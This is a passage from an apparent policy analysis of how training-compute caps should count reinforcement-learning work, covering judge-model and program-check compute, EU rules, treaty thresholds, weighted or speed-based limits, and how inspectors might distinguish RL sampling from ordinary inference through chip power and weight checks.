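Casper and colleagues propose exempting resources that others provide for free. This exemption would include a downloaded reward model, and the reasons for exempting public data apply to such a model too.

Compute that the developer uses to build on a public model should still count. The small verifier in *VerIF* started from an openly available 7-billion-parameter model and learned from the outputs of another open model, QwQ-32B. Training the two open models would be exempt, but generating QwQ-32B's outputs and fine-tuning on them would count.

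The six-month rule for a developer's own releases is too short for scorers. A verifier can stay useful for longer, especially for tasks such as checking proofs, so a cap should count the developer's own scorers no matter when it published them.

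## Should running judge models and program checks count?

Scoring a rollout uses compute, whether or not the developer had to train the scorer. A judge model scores by running inference, which can take more operations than everything the policy model does. Program checks run mostly on ordinary processors and add almost nothing to a count in FLOP. A cap should therefore count judge calls, but it can leave out most program checks.

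### What a judge call costs

A judge reads the question, the answer and its grading instructions, then writes a verdict. Like sampling, this takes only forward passes, so one call costs about

operations = 2 × judge's active parameters × (tokens read + tokens written).

If the judge has four times as many active parameters as the policy model and reads each answer once, judging takes four times as many operations as generating the answers. In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the updates take 6 × 10²³. A judge with 400 billion active parameters would need 8 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as sampling and updates together, so a cap that left out judging would count only half of the run's compute. With a judge of 25 billion active parameters, judging would take 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 6% of the total.

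These figures assume a short verdict, but many judges now write out their reasoning first. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on maths problems in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*. They limited questions to 2,000 tokens, answers to 15,000 and the judge's text to 20,000. At those limits, the policy model processes 17,000 tokens per answer and the judge 37,000. The table applies the formula to their four pairs of models and gives the number of GPUs for each job when the jobs ran on separate chips.

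| Policy model's active parameters | Judge's active parameters | Judging operations ÷ sampling operations | GPUs for sampling, judging and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 13 | 8, 8, 16 |
| 7 billion | 3 billion | 0.9 | 12, 12, 8 |
| 32 billion | 3 billion | 0.2 | 16, 16, 32 |
| 72 billion | 10 billion | 0.3 | 32, 32, 64 |

Judging and sampling received the same number of GPUs in all four cases, although the ratio of their operation counts varied more than sixtyfold. Memory probably explains part of this. The judge with 3 billion active parameters has 30 billion in total, and the chips have to hold all of them.

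Some judges also have to read much more than the answer. *Thomson* describes a reward for factual accuracy in research reports. A judge first splits the report into separate claims, then compares each claim with passages from the documents cited in the same paragraph. A further call checks whether any unsupported claims follow from supported ones. Splitting a report takes several calls, so the software does it once and reuses the claims for every reward that needs them. The tokens read include the source documents, which can be far longer than the report.

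### Rubrics graded item by item

A judge can grade an answer on a whole rubric in one call. Grading each criterion separately takes as many calls as there are criteria, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). *EvoLM* (2026) compares how many scores different methods need for a question with N answers and a rubric of R criteria. Its experiments used 8 answers per question. The last column below assumes 12 criteria and one call per score.

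| Method | Judge calls per question | With 8 answers and 12 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One call per answer for the whole rubric | N | 8 |
| A separate rubric for each answer, with every answer graded on every rubric | N² | 64 |
| One call per answer and criterion | N × R | 96 |

The number of operations isn't always proportional to the number of calls. Suppose the question and answer together have 1,000 tokens, and the rubric has 12 criteria of 50 tokens each. One call for the whole rubric processes 1,600 tokens, while 12 separate calls process 12,600, about eight times as many. But if the judge's software keeps its intermediate results for the question and answer, the 12 calls also process only 1,600 tokens. Plesner and colleagues arranged their prompts to allow this kind of reuse. A count should therefore use the tokens that the judge actually processed, which the inference software can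 log.

*RubricEM* (2026) describes training on long, multi-stage tasks in which one judge call scores all the stages of a rollout. It estimates that this cuts judge fees by 60 to 70% compared with scoring each rubric item separately, because the judge doesn't have to reread the long rollout for each item.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a method that generates four answers and four rubrics per question and grades every answer on every rubric. This takes 16 judge calls per question instead of 4, but the method uses half as many questions per step, so the number of calls per step doubles. Training took 60.5 hours, compared with 33.9 for a fixed set of rubrics. Judging was only part of the reason, since the method also performs a second update to improve the rubric writer.

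Some judge calls serve only to train the rubric writer. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a frozen judge tests each candidate rubric on a pair of stored answers, and the results determine which kinds of rubric the writer learns to produce. These calls belong with the compute for training a scorer. The accounts in this paper and in *EvoLM* leave out work done before the run, such as training a reward model.

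### What more judging buys

The case for counting judge calls would be strongest if more judge compute reliably produced a better policy model, but the evidence for that is weak.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, each with one of 12 judges. On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20, an expensive commercial model, and 0.45 with the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B. Across all the tests, two low-cost choices of judge were on average 1 to 3 points behind the best judge. Their estimated grading costs were 98.8 to 99.7% lower than those of the frontier models used for final evaluation. The researchers never trained a model with those frontier judges, so it is unclear whether the most expensive judging would have helped more.

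*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes its verdicts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model fitted with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a verdict from the model's internal state. Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe and 24.98 hours with the larger judge, and the policy model trained with the probe scored higher (0.643 versus 0.594). Preparing the probe took 500 answers labelled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43.

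A judge can also be too weak. When Plesner and colleagues used the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge the copy being trained, the copy's score on the medical questions fell from 0.33 to 0.11. A developer would notice this drop and choose another judge.

These results make counting judge calls less urgent than counting sampling, where extra compute can clearly replace updates. They also mean counting judge calls would do little harm, because a developer near the cap could often switch to a smaller judge.

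The better reason to count them is that an exemption would be easy to abuse. A judge that solves the problem before grading the answer does the same work as a policy model generating a rollout. If judging were exempt, a developer could have a large "judge" write full solutions and then train the policy model on them. The rule on generated samples would cover those solutions, but inspectors would have to find out which of the judge's texts ended up in the training data. If every call counted, they wouldn't need to trace the texts.

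### How to read the EU text

The European Commission doesn't mention running a judge or reward model, but its general rule for the cumulative count seems to include it, because the scores determine what the policy model learns.

The Commission's example of the 100 samples supports this reading. Finding the best 10 required ranking all 100, and if a model did the ranking, its forward passes were as necessary as those that generated the samples.

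A provider could argue that scoring should also be exempt, because training reward models is exempt and the Commission presents its exemptions as examples. But the distillation rules exempt training the parent model and still count generating its non-public outputs. Treating scorers the same way would exempt their training and count their use.

Leaving out a small judge would seldom put a provider's estimate outside the Commission's 30% margin of error. But in the example with the 400-billion-parameter judge, a provider that reported only sampling and updates would be off by 100%.

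### One judge for training and evaluation

Developers often use the same judge to both train and test a model. Because the European Commission exempts evaluations, a provider might try to classify all of the judge's work as evaluation, but scores that go into the reward clearly serve training.

Some tests fall between training and evaluation, such as those run during training to help the developer decide when to stop or which version to release. When software picks the version automatically, the tests are used to improve the model, so they are hard to call purely diagnostic. If people change their plans after seeing the results, the provider could instead cite the exemption for lessons learnt by humans.

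That second exemption probably also covers choosing the judge. Thomson Reuters graded a fixed set of answers several times with each candidate set-up, and rejected set-ups in which the differences between answers were no larger than the judge's random variation. None of the graded answers were rollouts used for training.

Tests during a run are likely to be a small part of the judging. Plesner and colleagues generated 960 rollouts per step and tested the model every five steps. If each test used the 140 medical tasks on which they scored the finished models, the judge graded 4,800 training answers for every 140 test answers, so tests made up about 3% of the answers it graded. A rule could therefore count all judging during a run and exempt only tests of the finished model. This would slightly overstate training compute but avoid disputes over whether each call was for training or testing.

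### Counting judges by their chips

Thomson Reuters counted the GPUs running its judge models as a separate block in the Commission's hardware formula. This method is straightforward, but the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation.

*RollArt* (2025) describes a run that reserved four GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 28 for rollouts. The four GPUs averaged only 7.4% utilisation because scoring came in bursts, which left them idle in between. If the GPUs running Thomson Reuters' judge models had the same utilisation, the 2.6 × 10²² FLOP it reported for judging the large model's rollouts would fall to about 4 × 10²¹.

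A busy judge could have high utilisation because it mostly reads, and reading uses a chip's arithmetic units much better than writing does. Its chips can therefore run closer to peak speed than those generating rollouts. In tests by Plesner and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B read 5,423 tokens per medical answer and wrote 91. On the researchers' hardware, this judge took 0.51 seconds of H100 time per answer, or about 14 GPU-hours for a run of 96,000 rollouts. Training the 8-billion-parameter policy model took about 24 GPU-hours, so the judge's chip time was substantial.

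If judging and training share chips, they don't have separate blocks of chips. *Range-GRPO* (2026) compares two methods. One uses one GPU for its reward model and four for policy training, and the other uses the same four GPUs for both jobs in turn. Zhao and colleagues built a system that moves GPUs between sampling, judging and training within seconds, and it can assign none, some or all of the cluster's GPUs to judging. A developer using such a system would have to log which job each chip was doing at every moment.

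Waiting time can also distort the count. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge for agents that operate computers. Most of the training overhead was time spent waiting for the judge's verdicts. Starting to judge before a rollout had finished cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round, though the number of operations the judge performed presumably changed little. Counting tokens with the formula above avoids all of these problems.

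### Judges run by another company

Many developers send rollouts to a judge model that another company hosts. The judge runs on that company's chips, so counting only operations on the developer's own hardware leaves out the judge's compute.

The training run in *RubricEM* used such a service. For each batch of 32 questions, with eight rollouts per question, the judge made 32 calls to write rubrics and 256 to score rollouts. Assuming one batch per step, it had made about 400,000 calls by step 1,400, the last fully evaluated checkpoint. If each call processed 30,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, a judge with 50 billion active parameters would have performed 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and one with 500 billion would have performed 1.2 × 10²². The developers' own allocation was 10,368 H100 GPU-hours, or about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 12.5% utilisation. Depending on its size, the judge may have increased that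 total by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The caller usually knows how many tokens it sent and received, because the service charges by the token, but not how many active parameters the judge has. Price is a poor substitute for that number. In the tests by Plesner and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 processed 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much. A price reflects the seller's margin and the model's reputation as well as its size, and two sellers can charge different amounts for the same open model.

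The rule suggested earlier for purchased samples would work here too. The seller would declare the operations per token for each model, and the buyer would multiply that figure by the tokens on its bill. If a seller refused, the buyer would have to assume a very large model. The result would often be somewhat too high, since the seller may reuse stored results for repeated text, but overcounting is safer than undercounting. A seller that did not want to reveal the size of its model could give the figure only to inspectors, who would do the multiplication.

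### Program checks and simulated computers

A program check can be demanding without using many floating-point operations. Zhou and colleagues use a remote service to check contest programs. A typical request contains 2,000 pairs of a program and a test input, which the service runs in parallel, returning the results in under 30 seconds on average. Their collection has about 9,100 problems and 450,000 tests and takes up more than 500 gigabytes. Many of the problems have several right answers, so a second program has to check the contest program's output.

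A FLOP count would register little of this work. Suppose that one core of an ordinary processor can perform at most 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Running 100 tests of 10 seconds each on an answer would then take at most 10¹⁴ FLOP. Generating a 10,000-token answer with a 32-billion-parameter model and training on it once takes 2.6 × 10¹⁵, so even this extreme case adds only 4%. The real figure would be far lower, because contest programs mostly compare, sort and add whole numbers, which are not floating-point operations. Proof checkers also perform few floating-point operations, because they manipulate symbols. A maths answer that takes 50 milliseconds to check adds at most about two millionths.

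Simulated computers add little compute for the same reason. Thomson Reuters gives each rollout in its agent tasks an isolated workspace where the model can run commands and edit files for up to one hour. One core running at peak speed for the full hour would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Sampling a 100,000-token rollout from the company's large model, which has 17 billion active parameters, and performing one update on it would take about 38 times as much. The core would actually perform fewer operations than this, because the workspace is idle for much of the hour while the model runs.

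Some simulators run on GPUs. *ReForge* (2026) describes training small models that choose the quality of streamed video, with a simulated network on the same GPU as the model. The simulation took between 45 and 60% of each step's time. These models are tiny compared with language models, so the same simulator would use little compute next to a language model's rollouts. But a detailed physical simulation for training robots could use a lot of arithmetic. An environment can also contain a language model, such as one playing a customer, and that model's operations can be counted with the same formula as a judge's.

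Measuring floating-point operations on thousands of rented processors would be a lot of work, and those operations would make up a few percent of the total at most. A cap could therefore exempt program checks and environments that run on ordinary processors and count any that run on AI chips or contain a neural network.

This exemption makes the count uneven. A maths run scored by a program and a writing run scored by a large judge can have identical sampling and updates, yet in the earlier example the first counts as 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the second as 1.6 × 10²⁴, even though the maths model may have learned just as much. A cap would therefore restrict training more for qualities that only a model can score, some of which matter for safety. For example, Thomson Reuters used judges to train its models to answer politically contested questions in line with a written set of principles. A developer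 can narrow the gap with a smaller judge, and Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks. Exempting all judge calls would also remove the unevenness, but it would leave the largest inference workload in some runs outside the cap.

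## Should RL compute be counted one for one or have its own limit?

Once rule-makers have settled which RL operations count, they have to decide how much each one counts. A plain sum treats an RL operation the same as a pre-training operation. If RL adds more capability per operation, a developer can stay under a cap on the sum and still produce a model much more capable than rule-makers expected at that level of compute.

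### What an RL operation adds

*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, argues that training a model to reason gains more capability per operation than further pre-training. Its main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 at a high effort setting. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The post puts the extra training at less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and estimates that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Nobody outside OpenAI can test that estimate, but it is plausible because scaling laws relate performance to the logarithm of compute, and on that scale 10% more compute is only about a twenty-fourth of a tenfold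 increase.

Their second example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 RL steps. The post's estimate that RL used a fifth as much compute as pre-training is probably too high, so the gain per operation was probably larger than the post implies. Erben and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's RL as unusually productive, but warn that a single model may not be representative.

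The o1 comparison mixes the effect of RL with the effect of length, because o1-high also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), attributes most of the gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model to longer answers. In his example from Anthropic's Claude models, RL gave a modest improvement at equal length, and answers about 30 times as long gave a much larger one. RL also contributed to the second improvement by teaching the model to use the extra length productively. But a training cap doesn't count the compute used to generate longer answers after training.

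Ord also finds that returns fall as RL grows. In OpenAI's o1 charts, 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. He concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in answering compute takes about 10,000 times as much RL. Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute makes the total about 1.1 times as large. Once RL equals pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

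Ord's rough estimate is that a 100-fold increase in pre-training is worth a millionfold increase in RL. A tenfold increase in pre-training is then worth a thousandfold increase in RL. If gains in both stages rise with the logarithm of compute, the value of one more operation shrinks in proportion to the operations already performed, which gives

value of an RL operation ÷ value of a pre-training operation = pre-training compute ÷ (3 × RL compute).

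The table applies this formula. Its last column assumes that a better algorithm doubles the gain from each tenfold increase in RL.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training compute | Value of an RL operation, relative to pre-training | With a better RL algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 67 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 33% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These ratios depend on uncertain estimates. Ord calls his comparison with pre-training an educated guess, and Epoch AI's reply to him, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), recommends caution about the 10,000-fold figure because it depends on slopes read from a few data points. The reply also cites a comparison in which a better RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much lower compute than OpenAI used.

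That comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and found that its gains followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

C is the RL compute so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, doubling the compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 67% of its maximum gain. Doubling it from four times C_mid takes the model from 80% to 89%, although this doubling adds four times as much compute.

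The maximum pass rate also depends on the method. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the curve's predicted maximum from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind with more. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so some of the differences in efficiency come from idle chips and would disappear in a count of operations.

An RL operation can also be worth less than a pre-training operation from the start. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, researchers pre-trained small models on records of chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. For a 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute spent on RL that gave the best results rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. Models with more pre-training also improved faster during RL, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on maths text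 showed the same pattern. These results are for solving a puzzle on one attempt. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL barely improved the larger models' results, and more pre-training often helped more.

The best share of training compute to give RL may not keep rising as the total budget grows. In the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), RL's share rises at first, then falls, while pre-training receives the largest share.

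A developer that divides its compute well moves operations from pre-training to RL until one more operation adds the same amount in either stage. In the table above, that happens when RL reaches a third of pre-training compute, or two thirds with the better algorithm. The claim by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers therefore applies to developers that have not reached that point, and to those that start from someone else's open model without pre-training of their own.

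### One run under four designs

The table below applies four designs to a hypothetical model that uses 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and then 2 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, including sampling, scoring and updates. The cap of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on total compute is illustrative. The durations assume 25% utilisation in pre-training and 12.5% in RL, the midpoints used earlier.

| Design | Limit | This run | Result |
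|---|---|---|---|
| Single total | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal |
| Separate limits, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training | 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP | RL illegal |
| Weighted total, RL × 2 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal |
| Weighted total, RL × 5 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Speed limit | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | At least 6.5 days | Legal |
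| Speed limit | 16 H100s | About 11 years | Legal but impractical |

### A single total

If all training compute counts toward a single total, the rule needs no boundary between training stages, so a developer gains nothing by calling RL something else. Erben and colleagues recommend including potential training methods by default, partly because a rule built on specific techniques would need constant revision. Drafters can still account for how productive RL is by setting the cap at a level they consider safe for the best mix of pre-training and RL.

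The drawback is that the total doesn't show how compute was split between pre-training and RL. A model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and no RL has the same count as the one in the example, but is probably much worse at reasoning. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers expect the total to become a worse guide to capability if RL keeps improving models as it scales up, because a model could then far exceed the expected capabilities with a fraction of the threshold compute.

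A single cap on total compute also works badly for models that already exceed it. If the base model's compute counts, a small company cannot legally fine-tune an open model that exceeds the cap, even if the fine-tuning takes only a few hundred GPU-hours. If only new operations count, any developer can use the full cap to train the strongest available open model further.

### A separate limit for post-training

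The draft by Scher and colleagues defines any further training of a model created before the agreement entered into force as post-training, even training on ordinary text, so the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Many of these have weights (the model's parameters) that anyone can download, so governments cannot feasibly stop people from using them. Governments could still prevent large modifications, because those need many chips.

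Without the post-training limit, a developer could take DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and add another 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit reduces the permitted addition to 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5% of the compute already used to train the model.

The limit would still leave room for a lot of RL, since the run that produced R1-Zero would probably have been legal. It would do more to prevent the next tenfold increase in RL compute than to prevent the first large gains from RL. But many of those gains are already in open models, so a developer starting from a model such as R1 would have to look for gains that take more compute.

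Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one sets a numerical limit for post-training. The table gives the limits in the four proposals that set any, whose first authors are Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Ban on post-training above (FLOP) | Ban on speed above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
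| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Scher | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | – | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | – | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | – | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

Miotti's licence requirement for post-training applies to modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however much compute they use. This avoids the need to set a number for RL compute, but a developer often can't tell how much a run will improve the model until it is finished.

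Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds in their draft as best guesses that need further study. They explain in their notes why existing models need a lower limit, but not why it should be a tenth of the other limit.

Separate limits also give developers a reason to relabel stages. The draft's definition of pre-training includes "reinforcement-based optimization" done before any adaptation to particular tasks. The developer of a new model could mix general reasoning RL into pre-training and argue that the 10²⁴ limit applies to both. This loophole doesn't apply to existing models, because all of their further training is post-training.

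Developers could also get around the limit by splitting the work into several runs. Articles II and IV limit each run separately and don't add up successive runs on the same model. The developer in the example could do two RL runs of 10²³ FLOP each without exceeding the limit in either. Inspectors have to approve runs above 10²² FLOP and might refuse the second, but a rule that adds up all post-training compute since the agreement would be more reliable.

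A low post-training limit mainly affects companies that adapt other people's models, because they do no other training. At 12.5% utilisation and $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $450,000, and the 10²² FLOP at which the draft requires approval costs about $45,000. Thomson Reuters' continued pre-training, like its RL, would exceed the limit by the company's own figures if it started from a Qwen model released before the agreement. The RL for the two Cantonese models took less than 10²¹ FLOP if their developers used H100s at 12.5% utilisation, so it would need no approval. The technical body could also authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, though companies would then depend on its discretion.

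Combining the two designs would avoid some of these problems. New models could have a single compute limit for all training stages, which would remove the reason to relabel RL as pre-training. Existing models could have a separate allowance for all further training combined, which would prevent large additions without banning small ones.

### A weighted total

A weighted total multiplies RL operations by a fixed number before adding them to the rest. The example run counts as 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a weight of 2 and 3 × 10²⁴ with a weight of 10. Weighting addresses the complaint about plain sums, but the evidence does not support any particular weight.

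By Ord's estimates, one more RL operation should have a weight of 33 when RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute and 1.7 when it is 20%, and a better algorithm doubles both weights. Cheng and colleagues found that the results of RL also depend on how well the training problems suit the base model. The quality of the scorer matters too, and Wilhelm treats it as something a developer can scale separately. A weight that is right for one maths run may be several times too high for another run on the same model.

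Lowering the weight as RL grows doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a regulator multiplied all of a run's RL operations by the value in the table above for a run of that size. RL at 10% of pre-training compute would have a weight of 3.3, and RL at 20% would have a weight of 1.7, so either would add 33% to the total. The developer could enlarge the RL run without raising the count.

Higher weights also give developers more reason to relabel RL as fine-tuning. With a weight of 5 for RL and 1 for fine-tuning, a developer could freeze the model, generate answers, and fine-tune on the best ones, which would reduce the counted compute by 80% for the same number of operations. Extending the higher weight to all post-training would close that loophole, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests would then use up more of the cap. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers add that compute relates to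 capability differently for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Each might need its own weight, and nobody yet knows how these methods interact.

Frequent revisions would also cause problems, because a company may plan a model over several years. Erben and colleagues describe the difficulty when a definition changes between the start of training and release. With a weighted total, a newly published RL algorithm could justify a higher weight for RL compute, which could make a half-finished run illegal.

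Evaluations are a better way to deal with unusually productive RL than weighting RL compute, because they test what the model can do, while a weight relies on a prediction made beforehand. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body request copies of a model during a monitored run and pause the run if the model shows worrying capabilities.

### A limit on computing speed

A speed limit restricts how many operations a cluster can perform per second. Miotti and Aguirre propose such limits in addition to their limits on total compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a cluster can perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so it would need more than three years to reach Miotti's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

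Scher and colleagues would allow fast clusters but require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. A prohibited run outside those facilities would therefore be very slow. Sixteen H100s would need 73 days at peak speed to perform 10²³ FLOP, and about 19 months at 12.5% utilisation.

A speed limit removes the need to separate the steps of an RL run. It also restricts RL more than pre-training without setting a weight for RL compute. In the example, RL is a sixth of the operations but takes 29% of the running time, because the chips achieve only half the utilisation they do in pre-training. This effect shrinks if developers generate answers more efficiently.

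A large cluster is also easier to find than a hidden RL run. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which is close to Miotti's speed limit. Smaller facilities are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, so enforcing a far lower speed limit would depend on tracking the chips.

The main objection to a speed limit is that it also restricts work that isn't training. Serving millions of customers takes fast clusters, which a limit on all workloads would restrict. Exempting clusters that only run finished models would again require distinguishing sampling for RL from ordinary use. A speed limit also permits small, productive RL runs on strong open models. Under the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s limit, a developer could perform 10²³ FLOP of RL in less than a day at 12.5% utilisation.

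RL is also easier than pre-training to divide among sites. The sites that generate rollouts need new parameters only periodically and send back mostly text. Sending 100 billion one-byte parameters takes about 32 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the bandwidth above which Scher and colleagues treat separate machines as one cluster. Apple's RLAX workers fetched only every sixteenth version of the parameters, so a much slower connection would have been enough. A developer could therefore split one large RL run across sites that are each under the speed limit. The draft's definition also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", which would make these sites a single cluster however slow the connection, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working on the same model.

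## Can inspectors tell RL generation from ordinary inference?

A cap that counts RL sampling works only if inspectors can tell that sampling from ordinary inference. In the earlier example of a run that trains on a tenth of its samples, sampling and updates together take 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but the updates alone take 6 × 10²². If the developer described the sampling as customer service and inspectors could not show otherwise, the run would pass under a cap of 10²³ FLOP. A sampling rule that inspectors cannot check therefore restricts dishonest developers no more than an updates-only cap, while honest developers must count all their sampling.

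Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chip monitoring starts with determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. RL sampling doesn't fit this division, because a chip generating rollouts runs a model one token at a time, as a chatbot's chip does, and software can switch a chip between the two jobs within seconds. Chip measurements can reveal gradient updates but probably can't distinguish RL sampling from serving customers. Inspectors can get better evidence from where the model's weights came from and where its outputs go.

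### What the chips' power use reveals

Training and inference use electricity differently. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier fitted to these recordings separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the software changes the model's parameters. The chip briefly draws much less power during this step, probably because memory speed limits the update.

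A chip that only generates rollouts performs no backward pass or optimiser update, so the classifier would presumably label its work as inference, which is physically correct. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded fine-tuning and ordinary inference but did not record RL.

Training also produces a pattern in the power use of a whole building. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so their combined power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of cases with no training run. A meter that takes two readings a second is enough for this method.

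Customer inference normally has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Rollout workers that run independently, as in RLAX, would probably look like customer inference. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that some legitimate inference can resemble training. Large offline batches, such as bulk evaluations, may repeat a regular cycle and set off a false alarm.

Inspectors could also record what the declared work looks like on the operator's own chips and later investigate anything that looks different, which avoids having to tell training from inference. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be practical because much of the world's inference will probably run on a few popular models, each with its own recognisable pattern.

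Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a GPU's supply current can reveal undeclared training, using one H200 and a 168-million-parameter model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Over a day of continuous monitoring, it found all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

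An alarm from this check means the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. Kimpson's monitor also responded to non-AI work, and the check flagged a training run that threw away every update. The check could help with RL if the rollout chips run a model of a different size from the one the company serves to customers. If they run the same one, it probably won't. Scher and Thiergart expect a model's chip activity to look very similar whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. A newer version of the weights changes the numbers in the calculation but not the kind or quantity of operations, so its chip activity should look similar too. Nobody has yet published a test of this on RL rollouts.

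The balance between reading prompts and writing answers may give inspectors a weak hint. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the check flagged all prompt reading, because reading is limited by arithmetic and writing by memory speed. RL on maths problems involves short questions and very long answers, whereas a service that summarises documents mostly reads. But a customer who gives a reasoning model a maths problem produces the same balance as an RL run.

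The check would also be laborious to run at scale. Inspectors would need recordings of every declared workload, made over several sessions. In an exploratory test, a reference made from one short session flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. Kimpson counted one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs with a probe each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is very weak evidence of the true rate.

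Inspectors who find the updates can still work out a minimum for sampling. Every token the trainer uses had to be sampled first, so if the trainer uses each token once, sampling took at least a third as many operations as the updates. In the example, updates of 6 × 10²² FLOP imply at least 2 × 10²² FLOP of sampling. The remaining 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP went into samples that the trainer never used, and inspectors could not detect those samples by measuring the trainer.

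### Signs in the weights, the requests and the network

The regular arrival of new weights is probably the best sign of RL sampling. In the RLAX experiment, the rollout chips received new weights about every 12 minutes. A company normally serves customers with the same weights for days or weeks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists, among other checks, a requirement that any model used for large-scale inference have a declared training history. Inspectors could use this requirement to tell RL generation from ordinary inference, because a rollout chip holds an intermediate version from an unfinished run, which would match no declared release. They could compare a checksum of the weights on the chip with the checksums of released models, without learning anything about the model itself.

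This sign would miss training methods that generate all their samples from one fixed model, as the preference tuning of Tülu 405B did, because no new weights arrive. Erben and colleagues also expect that developers may come to update their models continuously. If customers then received new weights every few hours, the difference between RL generation and ordinary inference would shrink.

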